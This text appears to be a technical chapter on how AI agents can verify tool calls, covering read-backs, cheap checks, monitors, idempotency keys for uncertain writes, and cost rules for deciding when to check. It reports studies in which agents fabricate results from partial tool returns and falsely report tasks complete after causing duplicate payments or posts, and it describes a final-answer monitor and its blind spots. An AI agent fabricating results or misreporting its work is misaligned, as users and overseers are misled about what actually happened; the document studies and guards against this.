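A backup helps only if someone notices that something is missing. An agent that has predicted a call's effects can itself check for damage by comparing the prediction with what the call returned and with a read-back, a separate read made after the write.

In the purge_drafts example, the return value and a fresh list of drafts match the prediction, but one of the 18 files shared with published pages no longer opens. The agent should stop and find out why before it reports that the job is done or deletes anything else.

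A mismatch can have causes other than a faulty tool. If purge_drafts had returned 209 instead of 212, a colleague might have edited three of the drafts a minute earlier, so that they no longer qualified. The agent can check the edit dates of the three remaining drafts. If the dates are recent, it can go on. If they are old, the tool skipped drafts it should have deleted. The prediction can also be wrong, as it was for meirelon, who saw the volumes still in Railway's list and repeated deletions that had already worked.

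### What a read-back should cover

A read-back can easily test too little. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe an agent that adds an invoice to a table. If the write stops halfway, the row may exist with no amount in it, and a check that only looks for the row will pass. Their check therefore requires

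(the row exists) ∧ (its invoice number is the one requested) ∧ (its amount is the one requested),

where ∧ means "and". Someone has to write such a condition for each task, and can leave part of it out. In a second task, the agent has to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message, but the condition printed in the paper covers only the customer's status and activation date.

The check can return "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" is necessary because many services keep several copies of their data and don't update them all at once. A read just after a write may reach a copy that doesn't have the change yet, so the agent should wait and read again before it decides that the write failed.

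In a simulation of the customer task, agents that repeated failed calls without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs, while agents that checked but never repeated a call succeeded in about 80%. The difference came entirely from duplicate actions, which fell from about 42% to 20%. The test can't separate the benefit of checking from that of not repeating calls.

Read-backs can also make the agent's final report more accurate. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested three models with tools that sometimes reported success after a write had failed, or failure after it had worked. When the models could check the postcondition, the share of runs with a wrong final claim fell by 27.8 percentage points. The drop was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already worded its reports cautiously enough to avoid these errors. In a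 smaller test where the tools overstated what a partly completed write had done, the check raised the share of correct final claims by 51.9 points.

### Five cheap checks

The numbers in these examples are invented.

An agent can check whether a return is complete by comparing it with a separate count. Suppose the agent asks for October's orders and gets 1,000 rows. Counting those rows would only confirm that there are 1,000, so the agent should ask the database how many orders it holds for October. If the answer is 3,412, the return is partial.

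Suppose a tool returns an invoice with lines of 120, 80 and 45 euros and a total of 265, but the agent adds up the lines and gets 245. The extra 20 euros may be a delivery charge that the tool doesn't list as a line, or the total may be wrong. The agent can look for a delivery charge before it pays the invoice.

An agent can check some results with an inverse operation. Suppose a tool gives 2 and 4 as the solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Putting 4 into the equation gives 16 − 20 + 6 = 2, not 0, so 4 is wrong. This works less well if the same tool performs both operations. For example, a currency tool might divide by the exchange rate when it should multiply, and multiply when it should divide. It would turn 500 euros into the wrong number of dollars, then turn those dollars back into 500 euros.

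A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from all the bytes of a file. An agent can compare the checksums of a file and its copy without reading either file. If the checksums differ, the copy is damaged.

**A sample of records that should not have changed.** If a call has damaged a share f of these records, a random sample of n records will include at least one damaged record with a probability of about

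1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose the published pages use 1,800 files and purge_drafts has deleted 18 of them, so the missing fraction f is 1%. If the agent checks 50 files at random, it has about a 40% chance of finding the damage, and it would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. But if the agent has already listed the files that drafts and pages share, it only needs to try opening any one of the 18. Random samples are good at finding widespread damage, but an agent usually needs some idea of where to look to find a few damaged records.

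### When agents build answers on faulty returns

Agents often skip such checks. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that required real files and databases, a local web server and a command line. The researchers made one call in each task fail in one of nine ways, and designed every task so that the agent could still reach the answer another way. This gave 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

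A model compared each final answer with the known correct one and classified it as correct, as an admission that the agent had no result, or as fabrication, which is Kaynar and colleagues' term for stating a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Admitted having no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
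| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often. An agent's success rate therefore poorly predicts how it behaves when it fails.

How often agents fabricated also depended on the kind of fault. When the tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, they fabricated in 15.3% and admitted they had no result in 78.1%. In one run with a partial return, the agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", although the correct total was 48,750.

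"Fabrication" is a harsh word for this answer, because the agent added the numbers correctly and invented only the phrase "across all rows". The 38.3% is probably too low an estimate of the effect of partial data, because in 101 of the 324 runs of this kind, the planned fault either never occurred or left the return unchanged.

To test whether the content of the return caused the difference, the researchers made the same call fail in three ways. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a partial return, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. They also found the correct answer more often after that message (60.5%) than after the partial return (42.0%). When a tool can't return all the data, it would therefore be better for it to return an error than part of the data.

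Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the kind of fault than on the model, but the evidence for this ranking is thin. The kind of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4%, so most of the variation has other sources, such as the task.

In 91% of runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Repeating it would not have helped much, because the researchers had set these faults to persist. If the data came from a file, an agent could have checked for missing rows by counting the file's lines on the command line, which the fault did not affect.

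### A monitor that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. Once an error has appeared in a run, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the record after every step and may send the agent advice, for instance to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor checks it in four stages:

1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any return.
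2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that the program can check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
3. **Recomputing.** If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the program calculates it from the rows the agent received and objects if the results differ. This runs before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any return.
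4. **Drift.** A model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After an objection, the agent gets an explanation and may submit a revised answer once, so a mistaken objection does less harm. The researchers moved most of the checking into code because an earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

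With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Claude Haiku also fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. To supervise the steps, the monitor called a stronger model an average of 6.4 times per run, while the agents took 11 steps.

On partial returns, the monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of 324 such runs, because it responds only to errors and a partial return doesn't contain one. The checks on the final answer would not have caught the wrong revenue total either, because adding up the incomplete set of rows the agent received also gives 32,000. To catch the fault, the monitor would have to get the number of rows from another source.

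Written reasoning had a similar limit. When the researchers made the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, correct answers stayed at about 45%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial returns. Reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a table looks too short. But agents missed many partial returns even when they reasoned, because an incomplete table often looks complete.

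The researchers also tried instructing agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. This lowered fabrication after a refused file from 15% to 6%, and overall from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. On partial returns, fabrication was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it, since an agent that believes it has all the rows has no reason to report missing data.

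Asking an agent to reflect on its failures may not help either, since it has the same evidence as before unless it makes a new observation. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared ordinary agents with agents that also reviewed their own mistakes. The ordinary agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflecting ones from 35 of 52. The difference could be chance, and the models are old, but there is no sign of a benefit.

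### Checking at the far end

A check is most useful when the fault that spoiled the result can't also spoil the check. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains where to put such a check, using the example of copying a file from one computer to another. The first computer reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to the second computer, which reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. The disk, memory or software of either computer can damage the data, and so can the network.

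A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these dangers, so the program that copies the file would still need its own check. Saltzer and colleagues have the second computer read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate a checksum and send the result to the first computer for comparison. This single check covers every step, including steps nobody suspected.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which programmers relied on the network's own checks. The network verified a checksum each time data travelled from one gateway (a computer that connects two networks) to the next, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway had a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. It corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, although every checksum was correct. The owners had to compare their files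 with old printouts by hand.

The same paper explains why a message such as "delivered" is of limited use. The sender wants to know whether the other computer did what the message asked, and only the program that does the work can confirm that. "212 drafts deleted" is a better confirmation than "request received", but it still comes from the tool, not the website. To check the effect of purge_drafts, an agent can open a published page in a browser, as a visitor would. It will then see that the picture is missing, whether the tool, the image host or a link caused the problem.

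Checks along the way are still useful because they catch common errors early and save the agent from starting again. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, partly because it can be hard to identify the ends. If the employee wanted to free up storage, for example, the far end also includes the amount of free space.

An obvious check can also miss an error by repeating the step that caused it. Searching again with the same path would not have exposed the grep_search fault. If a service ignores an unknown filter name and counts every record, fetching the records with that filter and counting them gives the same wrong number. The agent should open a few of the records and check whether they meet the condition the filter was meant to apply.

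### Programs that fail together

A check that uses a different program may still fail when the original tool does. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

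Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The programs were good. In a million random tests, six never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same test by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none of them fails is

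P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

If P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the expected number of joint failures is 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁). This is about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but Knight and Leveson observed 1,255.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The specification was clear on this point, but the geometry was easy to get wrong.

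Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested only one small program and had never claimed that the method was useless. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support both Knight and Leveson's finding and their caution. They gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies and tested 48 of the resulting programs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs needed the smallest circle around three points but used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

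Majority votes among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. When two of the three programs contained the mistake about circles, voting could not correct it.

Other tasks give similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three.

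This also limits the value of asking a second model to check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a widely used set of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Disagreement between two models gives the agent a good reason to look further, but agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, and checking the file or database directly would usually be better.

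### Every check is also a tool

One can object that these checks only move the problem, because a read-back is also a tool call and that tool may be faulty too. Checking the read-back would require a third tool, and so on without end. Even the hardware can be at fault. *Cores that don't count* (2021) reports processor cores that passed their manufacturing tests and still sometimes calculated wrongly.

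The objection is right that no number of checks makes an agent certain. But a check doesn't have to be infallible to be useful. It only has to catch some of the faults that the agent would otherwise miss. Let p be the probability that a tool's result is wrong, s the share of those cases in which the same fault also spoils the check, and m the probability that the check misses a fault in the remaining cases. The probability that a wrong result gets through is

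p × (s + (1 − s) × m).

Suppose p is 1% and m is 5%. If the tool and the check share no faults, a wrong result gets through once in 2,000 calls. If they share a fifth of their faults, one gets through about once in 400. Adding a second check with the same weakness only lowers this to about once in 500, because no number of such checks can catch the errors from shared faults. Replacing the check with one that works differently helps more than adding others of the same kind. The regress of checks also ends in practice, because each further check soon adds very little.

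A match on a specific value is stronger evidence than a match on "yes" or "no", because a broken yes-or-no check may give the expected result by luck. If a tool returns 3,412 orders and a separate count also gives 3,412, two unrelated faults are very unlikely to have produced the same wrong number.

When the two results differ, the agent doesn't know which one is wrong. It can try the check on a case where it already knows the answer, such as searching for a word it has just read in the file. It can also choose simple, widely used programs for its checks. Counting the lines of a file, for example, can go wrong in fewer ways than calculating revenue by region. A check that only reads will rarely do damage itself, even when its answer is false.

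## Retrying when the outcome of a write is unknown

An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer 80 euros. Thirty seconds later the call returns "timeout", which means only that no reply arrived in time. The request may never have reached the service. The service may have charged the customer before the network lost the reply. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the charge will go through later. The agent gets the same message in all three cases.

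If the agent repeats the request, it completes the payment in the first case but charges the customer twice in the other two. If it gives up, it never charges twice, but the bill stays unpaid in the first case. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that an action is fairly simple to perform at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by sending requests until a confirmation arrives, but harder to perform exactly once.

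The table shows how many times the customer pays, assuming that a completed charge is visible at once.

| What the agent does | Request never arrived | Reply lost | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks for the charge and repeats if it finds none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repeats with the original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some writes are safe to repeat. Closing a ticket twice leaves it closed, and a second call to purge_drafts with the same date has no old drafts left to delete. But a second charge, email or social media post is a new event, even if the agent refunds the charge later.

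### Why looking first is not enough

A read-back tells the agent what to do if the reply was lost, but not if the request is still on its way. In September 2026 Li proved that no way of looking first can solve this, unless the agent knows how long a request can take. The argument compares two possible worlds:

1. In world A, the service never carries out the original request. In world B, it does so after a delay.
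2. The agent gets a timeout in both worlds. Until the delayed charge becomes visible, every read also gives the same result in both.
3. To complete the payment in world A, the agent has to repeat the request at some point.
4. If the delay in world B is long enough, the agent has seen exactly the same things there up to that point, so it repeats the request in world B too.
5. The service then carries out both requests, and the customer pays twice.

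Suppose the agent always completes the payment in world A within a time T after the timeout. Let δ be the time from the timeout until the service carries out the original request in world B, and λ the time it takes a completed charge to show up in a read. Li's result is that the agent is certain to cause a duplicate in world B if

δ > T + λ.

Waiting longer before repeating the request makes T larger, but the delay can be longer still. Choosing at random whether to repeat the request doesn't help either. An agent that repeats it half the time fails to make half of the payments in world A and charges twice in half of the cases in world B.

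The proof shows that checking alone can't ensure that the agent always completes the payment and never charges twice. The agent can still wait if it knows the longest possible delay, ask someone who can see the service's queue, or leave the payment unfinished and tell the user.

### How an idempotency key solves the problem

An idempotency key is a unique label the sender attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Suppose the agent sends the charge with the key "invoice-4417", gets no reply, and sends it again with the same key. If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key and charges the customer when the repeat comes in. If only the reply was lost, the service finds the key in its records and returns the saved result. If the repeat arrives before the original, the service carries out the repeat and ignores the original. The customer is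 charged once in each case, so the agent doesn't need to know which one happened.

Li's second result is that, under several assumptions, a write happens exactly once if the agent repeats the request with the same key until it gets a reply. The service acts on each key at most once, and the agent doesn't stop until the service has acted at least once.

The agent has to include an idempotency key in its first request. If it adds a key only when it retries, the service can't connect the two requests. The retry also has to use the same key and the same request details. Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a key with different details, according to its *Advanced error handling* documentation.

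The service has to honour the key, and *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, warns that a sender can't assume this without knowing the service. The services it lists put the key in different places. PayPal, for example, expects it in a header called PayPal-Request-Id, and Square expects it in the body of the request. Using the Model Context Protocol doesn't guarantee that an agent's tool will honour the key, because the protocol doesn't enforce idempotency, as NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) points out.

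The service also has to store the key. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which reusing one can create a new charge. It therefore tells developers not to retry a request after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened to the original request.

Finally, the service has to finish any work it has started. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that version 1 of its API saves errors as well as successes. If the first request ends in a server error with status 500, every repeat with the same key returns that error, even though the charge may have gone through. The agent can then repeat the request safely but learns nothing new from it. Version 2 tries to complete unfinished work when the repeat arrives, which is closer to what Li's proof assumes.

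A program that creates keys also has to decide what counts as the same request. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) calculates the key from the task and the arguments of the call, so a program that restarts after a crash gets the same key. But if a customer intends to make two identical payments within one task, the service will drop the second. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also include the time period, which lets an identical payment through in a later period. However, if the program retries the first payment in the next period and recalculates the key, the retry gets a new key and can charge the customer twice. It is safer to create one key for each intended payment and save it before sending the request.

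### Six simulated services

Li then tested how agents handle uncertain writes in a simulation of six services: social media posts, payments, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out ordinary jobs such as announcing a new release on two platforms, opening a ticket and sending a summary. In most runs, Li made one write go wrong, and a program then used the services' records to count what had actually happened. The test covered nine models and 25,930 runs in total.

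Only payments and one of the four social media platforms accepted idempotency keys. The other platforms ignored them. The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate in the main experiment, excluding GPT-4.1, which completed only part of its runs.

| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
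| The service carried it out, then reported an error | Status 500 | 8% | 47% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models handled lost replies almost perfectly because they nearly always checked whether the write had gone through before retrying it. This check failed when the request was still in transit. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own and published it again. It then checked the list once more, finished the remaining steps and reported the job complete. Ninety seconds after the first attempt, the original post appeared as well. Given the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the human operator instead of guessing, and only one post went out.

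Double delivery is a silent failure, since the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only an idempotency key on the first request prevents it. Most writes in the simulated services accepted no key and were not safe to repeat, so the strongest and weakest models did about equally badly, and the 74% reflects the services more than the models.

Li's statistical analysis shows the same division. Differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates when an immediate read-back could reveal what had happened, but 8% when it couldn't. In the latter case, what the tool offered, such as a key or an up-to-date read, accounted for 81%. The program that ran the model made little difference, as three commercial coding agents had nearly the same duplicate rates as a minimal program with the same models.

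These figures don't measure how often agents cause duplicates in ordinary work, because Li planted the faults. They may be too low for agents that meet such a fault, because every task ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once. When Li removed that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests.

### Keys on every write

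Li also ran four of the models in a version of the environment where every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. The tool descriptions explained the new argument, and agents used it in 98% of the runs with a fault, so the models mostly needed the option rather than more training.

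The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. Agents repeated a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and this never produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first request had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key for the repeat, for instance by adding "-retry1", and both produced duplicates.

Sah and colleagues found a similar effect with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. In their test, the service carried out a write but the reply was lost, and a program automatically repeated the call. They counted only tasks that the agent could complete without the fault. Agents recovered in 21% of runs without keys. Recovery rose to 33% when the program attached keys but only three of twelve services recognised them, and to 97%, with no duplicates, when all twelve did.

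The same study tested writes that stopped halfway, such as a database change that had created only some of its tables. When each call carried a key, agents recovered in none of 315 runs. Sah and colleagues conclude that such keys can't repair a half-finished procedure. But the four services in this test didn't recognise keys, so the result doesn't show whether agents would recover with a service that used the key to resume the work.

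### False success reports

In 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also left the final report's list of uncertain operations empty.

Some of these reports were reasonable. After a double delivery, the agent had received one success message for one request and had no evidence of a problem. But an agent that repeated a write after a timeout knew that it had sent the request twice and had never learned whether the first attempt succeeded. It could have reported that the customer might have paid twice, so that someone could check.

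### When having no read-back was better

Surprisingly, the strongest models were more likely to duplicate a write when they could look up what had happened than when they couldn't. Among writes that had gone through despite an error, or were about to, they duplicated 28% when they could check current data, 31% when the data was delayed, and 13% when they couldn't check at all.

The difference arose because the agents asked the human operator in 87% of runs when they couldn't check whether the write had gone through, but when they could check, they usually did so, found nothing and repeated the write. They seemed to take the empty result as proof that the write had failed, although the check couldn't detect a request that was still in transit.

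An agent that checks whether a write succeeded before retrying it can still cause a duplicate, because a completed write may not show up right away. In Li's simulation, a sent email could take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. Among agents that checked before repeating a write whose reply was lost, 13.4% caused a duplicate when reads lagged behind writes, compared with 0.8% when reads were current.

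Many agents knew about these delays from the tool descriptions and waited, but they counted from the timeout instead of from when the service acted on the request. If the service sends an email 90 seconds after the request, which is after the timeout, the email may take another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. An agent that checks two minutes after the timeout is therefore too early. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request caused a duplicate.

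These results don't mean that developers should remove read-backs. The 13% comes from a single social media platform, and asking for help worked so well partly because the operator Li designed could see the true state of every write and always told the truth. The operator also took 15 simulated minutes to answer, long after a request with a 90-second delay had finished. A real colleague who looked at the same list of posts after one minute would have made the same mistake as the agent.

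A safety program that Li placed between the agent and its tools also gave false reassurance. The agent received a message that the program would check the outcome of a write before letting an identical one through. With this message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about delayed requests in 3% of runs, down from 12%. Its duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the program's check couldn't detect requests still in transit either.

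Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their program, which checks the outcome before repeating a call, leaves a "small window" for duplicates when a service doesn't accept keys. The window is small only if requests rarely arrive late. Li tested a similar program with four models, and for each one it changed the share of runs without failures or duplicates by at most three percentage points.

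### When waiting works

If a service guarantees that it carries out or drops every request within a time Δ, the agent can wait until

Δ + λ

after it sent the request, and then look. By that time a charge that went through must be visible, so an empty result means that it is safe to repeat the request.

Li tested this with a program that held back the agent's retry for a fixed time and then checked. Every run included a late request. In one version the delay was always 90 seconds, and in the other it varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the task without a duplicate, and the average simulated time per run.

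| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No added wait | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | – | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

When the delay was always 90 seconds, waiting two minutes prevented duplicates better than offering keys did, because agents sometimes forgot to attach a key. Waiting one minute hardly helped. With the variable delay, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs, since some requests took longer than that.

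The percentages depend on the delays that Li chose. A real service might rarely take more than a few minutes, but the agent usually doesn't know whether that is true of the service it is using. Li writes that few services document a maximum delay, and none of the simulated ones did. An agent can't safely infer a maximum from experience, because a service that has answered a thousand requests within two seconds may still have an outage that holds the next request in a queue for an hour.

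### A retry procedure

For a write that would do harm if it happened twice, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. Before sending the request, create a key for it and save the key. Also include a reference, such as the invoice number, that will identify the charge in a later search.
2. If no reply arrives and the service accepts keys, repeat the request with the same key and the same details. If the service answers that the first request is still running, wait and repeat it again with that key. Stop when the service may have deleted the key.
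3. If the service doesn't accept keys but documents a maximum delay, wait for that time plus the delay of the read, counted from when the agent sent the request. Then look for the charge, and repeat the request only if the charge isn't there.
4. Otherwise, don't repeat the request. Report the outcome as uncertain.

The procedure also applies to server errors, which can leave the outcome unknown just as timeouts can. If retrying with the same key keeps returning a saved error, the agent should look for the charge. If it still can't tell whether the charge went through, it should go to the last step. Stripe tells developers not to try a new key until they know what happened to the original request.

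Checking early is still worthwhile because it may settle the question. If the agent finds a charge with the right invoice number, the payment has gone through and doesn't need to be repeated. Only an empty result leaves the outcome unknown. Some services offer a more informative read that distinguishes a request that has failed permanently from one that is still pending. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats such proof of failure as sufficient reason to repeat a request without a key.

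An agent reporting an uncertain outcome should tell the user what it tried and how to check whether it worked. It could write: "The charge of 80 euros for invoice 4417 timed out at 14:05. I found no charge at 14:10, but it may still go through, so I haven't repeated it." The user can then check for the charge the next day or call the payment service.

This caution may leave the bill unpaid in the meantime. For some writes, a duplicate does less harm than an omission. If an agent is alerting an engineer to a fire in a data centre and doesn't know whether the message went out, it should send it again.

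### Why the harness should handle the keys

The harness can manage the keys instead of the model, creating a key for each intended write, attaching it and reusing it for every repeat, whatever the model supplies. When Li combined keys on every write with a program that attached them, agents completed 99% of runs without a duplicate.

Models can choose the wrong key when they see more than one. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a timed-out request, its original key and clear rules about what keys do. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the right key in all 40 trials. When the researchers added a second, useless key and described it as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 trials. It used the wrong key in 11 and left the request unresolved in 19. When they called the second key an "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly in 39. The two larger models, Sol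 and Terra, were right every time. The test covers only four simple tasks, but an agent's history can easily contain keys from other requests.

A harness that repeats calls without keys does more harm than good. Many programs automatically resend a request after a timeout, before the model sees any error. When Li added automatic repeats to the version where most services didn't accept keys, the share of runs completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. The model can't prevent these duplicates because it sees only the final success message. Developers should turn off automatic repeats for any write that lacks a key and is unsafe to repeat.

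## Deciding which calls to check

An idempotency key adds almost no overhead, so a harness can attach one to every write that accepts it. Previews, backups and read-backs take time and further calls. An agent that makes dozens of calls per task can't reasonably use all of them every time, so it needs a way to choose which calls to check.

### A cost rule

A check is worth making if, on average, it prevents more loss than it causes. The calculation uses six quantities, shown here with invented values.

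| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the call has a harmful fault | 0.02 |
| d | Chance that the check catches the fault in time to prevent the loss | 0.9 |
| L | Loss if nobody catches the fault | varies |
| c | Cost of the check | 0.50 euros |
| f | Chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong | 0.05 |
| R | Cost of a false alarm, such as the time someone spends looking into it | 10 euros |

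Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, the agent pays c, still loses L when the check misses a fault, and pays R when the check raises a false alarm. Checking is therefore cheaper when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R.

With the values in the table, the left side is 0.018 × L and the right side is 0.50 + 0.49 = 0.99 euros, so checking is worthwhile if the possible loss L is above about 55 euros. False alarms account for about half of the cost, so even a free check with the same false-alarm rate would be worthwhile only for losses above about 27 euros.

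The rule compares averages, so it treats one loss of 100,000 euros as no worse than a thousand losses of 100 euros. A small company that could not survive the larger loss should set L higher than that loss's cash value.

### purge_drafts and a currency lookup

Suppose replacing the pictures that purge_drafts removes from public pages would cost 2,000 euros. With the other values unchanged, a check prevents an average loss of 36 euros and costs 0.99 euros. Checking would still pay if the tool did such damage only once in 1,800 calls, so the agent doesn't need a good estimate of p.

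If the agent looks for a shared file after the call and finds it missing, it has caught the failure in time to prevent the loss only if there is a copy to restore. Without a copy, d is close to zero, however reliably the agent notices the damage. The backup is therefore part of the check, so c should include its cost. Even if copying the files raised c to 5 euros, checking would clearly be worthwhile.

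Now suppose an employee asks what a 20-euro lunch costs in dollars, and the agent looks up the exchange rate. A wrong answer might do a euro's worth of harm, so a check would save about 2 cents and cost 99 cents, and the agent should report the answer without checking it.

If the agent uses the same lookup to convert a 40,000-euro invoice, a 5% error in the rate costs someone 2,000 euros, as much as the missing pictures. L depends on what happens after the call, so checking only writes will miss some reads that lead to large losses. According to *TwinCheck* (2026), a system called SABER concentrates its oversight on actions that change something. That is a reasonable first filter, but it would miss a false "0 results" from grep_search, which can lead an agent to delete or rewrite working code.

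### Learning a tool's fault rate

For calls with a moderate possible loss, the decision depends on p, which the agent has to estimate from the tool's record. Suppose it starts by treating every fault rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, an assumption called a uniform prior. If someone has verified n calls and found faults in k of them, the expected fault rate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

After 50 verified calls without a fault, this is 1/52, or about 1.9%, which is close to the 0.02 in the table.

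After 50 clean calls, the chance of at least one fault in the next 50 is still about one half, on the same assumptions. The Federal Highway Administration's *Software Reliability* (2004), a handbook for US road agencies, calculates that a program with no failures in testing is about 99.9% likely to fail at least once if it then runs 1,000 times as much as it did in testing. The handbook recommends introducing software in phases, each several times larger than the last, and treating each phase as a test for the next. An agent could likewise have purge_drafts delete 2 drafts, then 20, then the remaining 190, and check the published pages after each step.

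This reasoning works only if past calls resemble the next one. If none of the first 50 calls involved a draft that shared a file with a published page, the agent can't use them to predict what happens to shared files.

The result also depends on the prior. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, point out that there is no unique way to represent complete ignorance. A uniform prior makes a failure rate between 10% and 20% as likely as one between 20% and 30%. They think a prior that makes a rate between 1% and 10% as likely as one between 10% and 100% is closer to how people reason about software. If an agent spreads its prior in this second way from one in a million up to certainty, the same 50 clean calls give an expected fault rate of about 1 in 475. Checking is then worthwhile only for losses above about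 530 euros, compared with 55 under the uniform prior. The check on purge_drafts is worthwhile under both priors, but a check against a 200-euro loss is worthwhile only under the uniform one.

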